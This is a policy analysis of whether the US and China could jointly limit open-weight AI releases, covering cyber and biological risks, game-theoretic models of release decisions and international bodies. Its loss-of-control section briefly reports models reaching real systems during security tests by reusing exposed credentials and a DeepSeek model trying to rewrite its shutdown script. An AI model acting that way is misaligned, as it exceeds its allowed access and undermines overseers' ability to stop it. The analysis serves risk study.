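A country whose companies lead might want a treaty to stop a rival from publishing models that are nearly as good and cost far less. In late 2026, an agreed limit on how capable published models can be would have little effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, which already keep their best models closed, but it could prevent Moonshot from publishing its next model. The United States would therefore gain more commercially from such a limit than China would.

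If Chinese companies took the lead and closed their best models, the positions could reverse. Beijing would have an advantage to protect and might begin to favour a ceiling. American developers would have less to lose by publishing, and Washington might see open weights as the best way to win back users. The two governments would therefore want restrictions at different times. They would be more likely to agree while the models were about equal and neither side knew who would lead, or if both feared some danger more than they valued first place.

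Chinese models stayed at least four months behind the American frontier between 2023 and 2025, on Epoch's measure, which does not suggest that a reversal is close. But four months is short compared with the years that a treaty on AI releases could take to negotiate. By the time the treaty was ready to sign, the government that first asked for it might be the one with a reason to refuse.

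## Which dangers of open weights do the two governments share?

The United States and China have little reason to limit open weights together unless both fear the same harm. Officials in each country have described many dangers of AI, but some come mainly from closed models, and others would hurt only one side. Cyberattacks are the most promising basis for an agreement, because both governments worry about them and testers have measured this risk best. Officials and experts also worry about biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and threats to political order.

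### How much do open weights add?

Researchers judge the danger of an open-weight release by how much more harm people can do with the weights than without them. This is the marginal risk, which NTIA described as unknown in 2024. A dangerous model can add little risk if people could already do the same things by other means. A criminal, for example, might otherwise have used a closed model under a false name, or ordinary hacking software.

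The standard is sensible, but it works badly when developers keep publishing slightly better models. Each release adds little to the one before, so a government that looked only at the latest addition would permit every release. After ten releases, the public could have a capability that the government would never have approved all at once. DeepSeek's release levels have this weakness because they compare a new model with those already available. A government could avoid this problem by also comparing each model with what people could do at some fixed earlier date.

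### Cyberattacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking and the defence against it within months. The review that President Trump set up the same month selects models by their hacking ability.

In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, similarly warned in writing of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of this upgrade but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

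Both of those models are closed, and Chen also criticises "closed-source ecosystems". A limit on open weights would leave Anthropic and its partners with Mythos and might deprive Chinese defenders of a free alternative. Both governments fear AI hacking, but Chen's examples do not show that Beijing fears hacking with open models.

Beijing has some reason to worry about open weights. A few programmers in California reported using AI to write a self-spreading worm that could have taken over millions of accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Once an open model can do this, many other small teams can try it too.

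#### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, AISI, the British testing institute, published its first estimate of the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models with closed models released earlier. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require an expert with ten years' experience.

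They also used simulated company networks. The main network, called The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
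| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the network suggests the new range fits the best open model better than open models in general. AISI puts less weight on the network tests because it has only a few of them.

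The testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The gap may also have widened since. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

Price also matters to attackers. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards on the open models hardly hindered the testing.

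#### The assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scores how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code they like, while the best models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

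On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Even a one-in-ten success rate is concerning because an attacker can easily try again, though failed attempts on a real network may set off alarms.

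The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for triggering alerts and had an attack route deliberately built in. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

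They also tested the American models with safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public uses those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal, the practical difference between K3 and a closed model may therefore be smaller than the test scores imply.

#### Attacks in late 2026

By November, attackers were using open models against real targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that security professionals use to test defences.

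The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui said that older open models, such as DeepSeek's, worked well enough for many of these groups. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

It is harder to say how much open weights contributed to this. NCSC staff wrote that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin 2026) quotes them as writing that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But they also described "an uplift in capability", because agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and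 cost little to run. Lower costs can make attacks that were already possible much more common.

Without open models, some attackers would turn to the illegal resellers and others to underground markets, which sell AI hacking services and models with their safeguards disabled, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). However, a provider that discovers a reseller can close its accounts, while nobody can shut off a downloaded copy. Open weights probably add risk here, but nobody has published a count of attacks by type of model that would show how much.

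#### Do open models help defenders more?

Defenders use the same models. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 after its break-in in July. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, and cost half as much. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without telling an outside company where its weaknesses are. If governments withheld open models, some defenders would lose a tool they can afford.

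Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more in the short term. He argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This seems right for systems that act on their own. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent could shut down the hospital it is meant to protect.

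The delay between closed and open models helps defenders too, because those with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws first. In December the NCSC warned of another large jump in frontier models' hacking ability (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). If open models still trail by four to seven months, anyone could have similar abilities without safeguards by the middle of 2027.

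#### Would this change Beijing's mind?

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets could lead Beijing to restrict releases, but that a more capable model would not be enough by itself. There would also have to be attackers who had the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and were held back only by the weakness of existing open models. Webster wasn't sure in August whether any such group existed. The attack in Argentina suggests that the skill required is falling, so the number of potential attackers is probably growing.

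Each government's willingness to hold back its country's models will also depend on who the victims are. Beijing would have less reason to do so if attackers used Chinese models mostly against Western companies, and the same would be true of Washington if American models mostly hurt China. The attacks described above hit neither country, but both run a great deal of old, unpatched software, and a criminal with downloaded weights can choose targets in either.

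### Biological and chemical weapons

An infectious disease released in one country would spread to others. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, argues that the biological risks of open-source AI "belong to no individual state but pose risks to all", and that they might force hostile states to cooperate. Chemical weapons do their damage locally, so a government could more easily see them as another country's problem.

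Both governments acknowledge that AI could help people make biological weapons. The White House's 2025 Action Plan warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. In China, a state standards committee has published an AI safety framework every year since 2024, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the latest edition. The 2025 edition listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI.

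In tests reported in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models outperformed experts with PhDs at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

None of this establishes that a novice with an open model could build a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* gives a reason to worry about the knowledge, which may be the main obstacle left if people can already get the materials. In January 2026 police and the FBI raided an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas home, run by the same person as an earlier one in California that had held thousands of vials of biological material. The raid is not evidence that AI helped anyone, though.

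Specialised biological AI tools add to the danger from general-purpose models. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 23% of the best of these tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 such tools have any safeguards. An agreement that covered only large language models would leave these tools available.

Chinese scholars have proposed limits on releases for this reason. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the work of Huang Li, who wants the state to forbid publishing any weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The proposal has no legal force.

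Webster thinks a laboratory demonstration of AI-assisted weapons work could alarm Beijing, but that officials could respond without banning open releases. For example, they could require developers to keep dangerous information out of the training data or to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Filtering the data would remain more effective than refusal training once users had downloaded the model. The American plan proposed a safeguard outside the models, under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Both governments may therefore take a danger seriously without restricting weights.

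### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. Chinese officials now discuss it openly. Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against it in July 2026. According to Martin's article on Chen, the new edition of the Chinese safety framework, which is guidance rather than law, identifies it as a core risk.

A think tank under China's industry ministry has gone further, listing "alignment resistance" and AI self-awareness as frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. But Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that Beijing treats AI more like electricity or the car, as a technology that regulation can manage.

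American policy is less explicit about the danger of AI escaping human control. The 2025 Action Plan called for research into controlling AI systems, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems they cannot predict, but that concern is more about reliability.

The clearest incidents have involved American developers. Martin reports in the article on Chismon that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script, which suggests that Chinese models can behave badly too, though this happened in an experiment by Concordia.

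If a model turns out to behave dangerously, open weights add to the risk because no company can switch off or retrain every copy. But people defending against a runaway open model would probably have stronger closed models. Nobody has a good measure of how these effects compare.

Chinese experts have told Webster that the United States will probably meet extraordinary dangers first because it is ahead. Beijing could then study what went wrong and stop its own releases in time. This gives China a reason to wait, but waiting works only if American companies disclose what happened and Chinese models trail American ones by several months. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by less than that when Moonshot published it.

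Each side also suspects the other's motives. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the two powers were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks. But he said China feared "security" might become a pretext for holding back its technology. When asked about American labs' calls for a coordinated slowdown, Trump said the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way.

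### Political order

Political security was first on Chen's list of six dangers. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation, cheaply and in large quantities. American officials also worry about political content, but they object to Chinese models censoring it. Washington could therefore want a model to allow speech that Beijing would want it to refuse to write.

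This fear is a weak reason even for Beijing to restrict releases because, as Webster argues, the state's control of the internet already limits what dissidents could do with a model. Webster adds that if discontent grew too widespread for the state to contain, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

An engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason. Most people lack the computing power to run the best Chinese models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States has the computing power but already has stronger models. This argument is more convincing for propaganda than for hacking, where a single copy can do serious damage. But a group that only wants to spread rumours can use an older model it has already downloaded, so Beijing would not stop it by withholding the next Kimi.

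## Why is restraint hard even if both sides would be safer?

Two governments that fear the same harm may still both allow the releases that cause it. Each controls only its own developers, so before blocking a release it has to consider what that would achieve if the other government allowed a similar one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to analyze this problem, and a very simple game illustrates most of the difficulty.

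### The release game

Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have a model above some threshold of danger. Washington and Beijing must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to let the developer release the weights or make it withhold them. Three numbers describe what is at stake:

- If only one country releases, it gains *a* in users, influence and say over standards.
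- The country that withheld then loses *b*, because people start building on its rival's model.
- Any release costs both countries *h*, the harm that people do with the weights.

If both release, neither gains users from the other, and both suffer the harm. A second release doesn't increase *h*, because anyone who wants to misuse the capability can already download it. The units are arbitrary, and the values below (*a* = 3, *b* = 2, and *h* = 1 or 5) are only illustrative, because evidence about adoption and hacking gives only a vague idea of the real sizes.

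| What happens | One country's payoff | If *h* = 1 | If *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It alone releases | *a* − *h* | 2 | −2 |
| Both release | −*h* | −1 | −5 |
| Only its rival releases | −*b* − *h* | −3 | −7 |

If Washington expects Beijing to release, it expects the harm to occur whatever Washington does. Washington's payoff is −*h* if it also releases and −*b* − *h* if it withholds, so withholding loses *b* without preventing any harm, however large *h* is.

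Keeping a dangerous capability out of public hands is what economists call a weakest-link good, because one release ends the protection for everyone. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a community sometimes gets only the smallest contribution its members make to a public good, rather than the sum that economists usually assume. Each member can therefore hold down the total, just as the lowest stretch of a sea wall limits how well the whole wall protects.

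### When the gain is larger than the harm

When *h* = 1, if Beijing withholds, Washington gets 2 by releasing and 0 by withholding. If Beijing releases, Washington gets −1 by releasing and −3 by withholding. Releasing is better for Washington either way, and Beijing's calculation is the same. So both release and get −1, although both would have gotten 0 if they had both withheld.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. The release game is one whenever *a* exceeds *h*. Trust doesn't help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still release and collect the 2. To work, an agreement would have to change the payoffs. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 2 for any release would make withholding the better choice whatever the rival did, but somebody would have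 to be able to impose it on the United States and China.

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early and influential model of an AI race with a similar trap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a version in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.6 scores 0.2. A weaker team with capability 0.6 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%. The danger in that model comes from building the AI carelessly, whereas in the release game it comes from publication and can arise even when both developers have been careful.

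A government can also fall into the trap when it is only trying to protect itself. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that many steps a state takes to become more secure make other states less secure. Beijing might support a release so that Chinese companies don't have to depend on American models, but Washington would still see American developers losing users.

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did, and concludes that Britain should build. An official who compares only "we release", "they release" and "both release" will make the same mistake of leaving out mutual restraint.

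### When the harm is larger than the gain

With *h* = 5, if Beijing withholds, Washington gets −2 by releasing and 0 by withholding, so it should withhold. If Beijing releases, Washington gets −5 by releasing and −7 by withholding, so it should release. Each government does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to withhold or for both to release, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone.

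Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The release game is a stag hunt whenever *h* exceeds *a*.

Both governments prefer 0 to −5, so restraint looks easy. But a government that withholds is taking a risk on its rival. Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's judgement, that Beijing will withhold. Washington's expected payoffs are:

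- from withholding: −(1 − *p*)(*b* + *h*)
- from releasing: *p*(*a* − *h*) − (1 − *p*)*h*

The term (1 − *p*)*h* appears in both and cancels out. Withholding is then better if *p*(*h* − *a*) exceeds (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *b*/(*b* + *h* − *a*). With these numbers, the threshold is 2/(2 + 5 − 3), or one half, so Washington should withhold only if it thinks Beijing is more likely than not to do the same. Beijing makes the same calculation about Washington, so a rumour that one side is wavering could be enough to make both release.

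The formula also shows what would make restraint easier or harder. If *h* rises to 10, the necessary trust falls to about 22%. If *b* rises to 8, the necessary trust rises to 80%. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, which *b* represents here, drives the security dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve without food today takes the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do.

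A government could lower *b* by keeping a finished model ready to publish. It would notice a rival's release at once, and could respond before many users switched to the rival's model. If that cut *b* from 2 to 0.5, the government would need to be only 20% confident that its rival would hold back. But the rival may think the government is preparing to release the model, and trust it less.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people manage weakest-link problems, where the smallest contribution sets the total, fairly well. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected players to leave the work to others least often in these problems, and their results strongly confirmed it. That makes sense because nobody can rely on others to make up for a missing contribution. But the players moved in sequence and could see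 earlier moves, whereas governments can't observe a rival's restraint in the same way. They can see when a rival releases a model, but a rival that has withheld one for a year can still publish it tomorrow.

#### Do newer models find the same two games?

Much recent work on AI races is about which of the two games the players are in. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most work, as assuming a prisoner's dilemma. It rejects that case, partly because one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. They tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived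 risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The release game changes in roughly the same way when *h* overtakes *a*.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives a rule for when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, the change happens once the chance of disaster passes 50%. If disaster would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Beyond the threshold, according to the post, the hard part is verification and assurance.

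Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state racing towards superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe if it wins. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a lot, their formulas imply that each state would pause alongside a pausing rival once catastrophe was about 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. Once catastrophe was about 9 times as bad, each would pause even if its rival raced, because it might still win and would then win safely.

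In the release game, no value of *h* makes it worthwhile to withhold alone, because a rival's release does the full harm whatever the other government decides. In this respect restraint over open weights is harder than restraint over development. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, based mostly on open letters, polls and the creation of safety institutes up to 2025. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence suggests growing concern, but it can't show how a government compares catastrophe with losing.

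*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much bleaker, concluding that players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting. In the release game, this happens only if each government is almost sure that the other will release. Otherwise, both hold back if *h* is large enough. At *h* = 100, for example, a 2% chance that the other will hold back is enough for a government to do the same.

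### A third party that publishes anyway

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind Mistral in France, or a thief who stole withheld weights and posted them. Let *q* be the probability that somebody outside the agreement publishes an equally dangerous model, and *h* the harm to Washington if such a model is published. Suppose Beijing is certain to withhold. If Washington withholds too, it expects to lose *qh*. If it releases, it gains an advantage *a* but suffers the harm, for a net result of *a* − *h*. Washington therefore does better by releasing if *a* exceeds (1 − *q*)*h*.

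With *a* = 3 and *h* = 5, that is true once *q* is above 0.4. The stag hunt then turns back into a prisoner's dilemma because the two governments can prevent less of the harm, even though the harm is as large as before and they trust each other completely. If five outside developers each have an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is already 41%.

Even a smaller *q* raises the trust that the two governments need. The requirement becomes *p* greater than *b*/(*b* + (1 − *q*)*h* − *a*). The minimum *p* rises from one half to two thirds at *q* = 0.2, and to four fifths at *q* = 0.3.

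These figures assume that Washington would still gain the full 3 when a third party also published, but it would probably have to share users with that party. If sharing halved its gain, *q* would have to exceed about 0.57 for releasing to be the better choice.

The length of the round also matters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that people find substitutes for a withheld model at a constant average rate. If the average wait for an outside release were one year, the chance that one had already happened would pass 40% after about six months. The two powers might manage to withhold a model for a few months but see no reason to continue for a year.

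The release game treats harm as all or nothing, but a few months may still be valuable if defenders use them. In one of Commey's examples, selected defenders get a model a year before the public. They take an average of two years to put protection in place, while adversaries take an average of three months to find a substitute, so the defenders have an 11% chance of finishing first. The same formula gives about 70% with the paper's baseline averages of about five months for defenders and just over a year for adversaries, though none of these values comes from data.

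Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding a model doesn't weaken that state, so it is worthwhile only if preventing misuse by less capable people outweighs the loss to defenders at home.

### Repeated rounds

Developers bring out new models several times a year, so the two governments would face the same choice repeatedly. This repetition can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier case where *h* = 1, each government might withhold as long as both have always done so, but release in every later round if either one releases.

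Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A government that keeps to the pattern gets 0 in every round. One that releases gets *a* − *h* now and −*h* in every later round, and those later losses are worth *hd*/(1 − *d*) today. Restraint holds if they are at least as large as the immediate gain of *a* − *h*, that is, if *d* ≥ 1 − *h*/*a*. With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1, *d* must be at least two thirds.

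The discount factor has to account for more than impatience. If a government sees a 40% chance that the next generation of models will settle the race, it gives later rounds at most 60% of their full value, and restraint fails. Jervis adds that leaders can't bind their successors. Presidents who expect their successor to abandon an agreement have less reason to keep it now.

Players must also be able to tell cooperation from defection, as Oye (1985) stresses in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Open-weight releases are easier to detect than secret research because the rival can see when a model is published. But the rival may not have a comparable model ready. If it takes one extra round to respond, the first government collects its gain twice and *d* has to be at least 0.82. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect when companies can temporarily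 hide their latest capabilities, since a longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. At low risk the companies race. At intermediate risk they may settle into either racing or pacing themselves, and at high risk racing can't last. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. High risk encourages restraint more in this model than in the release game because a company can pause until safety research catches up, but governments can't do that with weights they have already allowed to be released.

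Secrecy does harm here, although Roussel and colleagues note that in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing more about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. That model has a single race, in which the knowledge tempts players to skimp on safety. When there are later rounds, players can also use what they know to punish defection. Two governments that wanted to keep an agreement would therefore need to learn about each other's releases quickly and expect the agreement to last.

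Endless punishment is also a harsh response to what might have been a leak. With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1, one or two rounds of retaliation would not deter a government that values the future even slightly less than the present. Three rounds would deter it only if *d* were at least about 0.81, and one stolen model could then end restraint for three generations of models.

### A leader with paid business to lose

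So far the two countries have been identical. Now suppose that one of them leads, and that its companies would lose paid business worth *c* by publishing their best model. If its rival releases, the leader gets −*b* − *h* by withholding and −*h* − *c* by releasing, so it releases only if *b* exceeds *c*.

When *c* = 4 and *h* = 1, the leader does best by withholding, no matter what its rival does. The trailing power knows this and releases, so it gains 2 and the leader loses 3. This resembles late 2026, when the leading American companies kept their best models closed while Moonshot published its own. Roussel and colleagues find a similar outcome, in which the leading state pauses while the trailing one races.

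The leader then has a strong interest in an agreement, but its rival has none. The leader can't threaten to publish in return, because doing so would hurt it more than the rival's release does. It could instead offer the rival a concession. With these numbers, a concession worth between 2 and 3 would leave both better off than the rival's release would.

If *h* is 5, the same commercial interest makes restraint easier. The leader still won't publish, so the trailing power needn't worry about being left behind. Because it would lose 2 by releasing alone, the trailing power withholds too. This rules out the stag hunt's bad outcome without either side having to trust the other's promises.

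Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, find a similar difference between leaders and followers in a model that leaves out harm from misuse. In their model, a developer that opens its work gains progress from outside contributors but also helps its competitors, and it cares about its position relative to the best of them. If everyone else is closed, a developer benefits from opening when doing so would advance it more than its best competitor. Developers far behind are more likely to meet this condition, since the leaders have little to learn from them. The leader's commercial reason to stay closed, *c*, could weaken if free models took its paying customers anyway.

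### What the game leaves out

Neither Washington nor Beijing acts as a single player. A commerce ministry may care mainly about *a*, the users to be won, while a security ministry worries about *h*. Which game a country is playing could depend on which officials make the decision. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their model and mention American elections, which can make a short-term gain attractive even when restraint is better for the country over time.

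Companies also have different payoffs from their governments, because a company may keep most of the gain from a release and bear little of the harm. Suppose a company gains 1 from a release that does harm of 5, and bears a tenth of that harm. It comes out 0.5 ahead and publishes, although its country may lose overall. Conversely, Commey notes that a company may withhold a model to protect its subscriptions when society would be safer if defenders had it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market is large enough, companies race to AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. A government that wanted to withhold models would first have to overrule its own developers.

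Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements. The objection applies here because governments can talk, link releases to chips or trade, and choose a middle course, such as releasing a model trained without dangerous material. Such games are more useful for working out what an agreement would need than for predicting whether one will happen.

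The most serious omission is that nobody knows *h*. If a release has a 10% chance of causing harm of 50, its expected harm is 5, but the two governments may not agree on either number. Suppose Washington believes that *h* is 5 while Beijing believes it is 1. Beijing will release its model whatever it expects Washington to do, and if Washington knows that, it does best to release too. Washington will also release if it merely thinks it more likely than not that Beijing sees little danger, even if Beijing is actually just as worried. The two governments may therefore have to agree on how dangerous a model is before either can trust the other to withhold it.

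## What would an arbiter take from each power, and is open-weight policy the reason they refuse?

An international body could help Washington and Beijing agree on how dangerous a model is, but what they would have to give up depends on its powers. A government gives up almost nothing to a body that summarises research, while one that can forbid a release takes over a decision that each government now keeps for itself. The United States has voted against even a body that only summarises research. China has supported several bodies, but none has any authority over Chinese developers. Open-weight policy explains little of this, because both governments are just as protective of their authority over closed models.

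### From shared information to a veto

International authority over releases could take five forms, from the cheapest for a government to the most expensive.

| Form of authority | What a government agrees to do | What it gives up | Nearest example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Tell others about incidents, research and policy | Some secrecy, on matters it chooses | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
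| Advisory assessments | Let an outside body publish its view of the risks | Control over the public account of those risks | UN scientific panel |
| Common thresholds | Withhold weights above an agreed level of danger, judged by its own tests | The freedom to set that level | None that includes both powers |
| Mutual notice and testing | Announce a release in advance and let the other side test the model | Secrecy about unreleased models, and some time | None that includes both powers |
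| Binding veto | Stop a release if the arbiter forbids it | Release authority | None |

Moonshot, for example, could ignore the assessment of Kimi K3 that British and American testers published before the model's release, because it was only advisory. If there had been a common threshold, Beijing would have compared K3 with it and might have found, honestly or conveniently, that the model fell below it. Under mutual testing, the Americans would have had better access and Beijing would have heard their objections first, but Beijing would still have decided whether to allow the release. A veto could have required Beijing to stop its own company on a foreign body's orders.

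A government gives up much more under the arrangements towards the end of the list. With common thresholds, it can still keep its unreleased models and test results private. Testing by a rival exposes both, and a veto also requires the government to obey the arbiter.

An arbiter would have to test an open-weight model before publication, while the weights were still secret. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, the arbiter could order the developer to switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model could not switch off copies that others had already downloaded.

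### The United Nations bodies

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on its governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts publish an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but they have no mandate to test models. The Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, does not cover military uses of AI.

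At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the panel presented a report that its members had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The next meeting is in New York in May 2027. A body that meets once a year could not rule on releases that happen every few weeks, even if governments wanted it to.

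Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. Even so, the United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

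### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. It is independent of the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

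By November WAICO had 38 founding members but was still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, making China the first country to ratify it, Xinhua reported. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it was probably not yet in force. A foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building AI capacity in developing countries.

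According to Magliveras's article-by-article reading of the agreement, WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, training, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging "joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem". None of these functions involves inspecting a model or stopping a release. WAICO therefore belongs with the bodies that share information, though its work on standards could one day lead to common thresholds. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue binding principles without a new treaty, but its members would have to want them.

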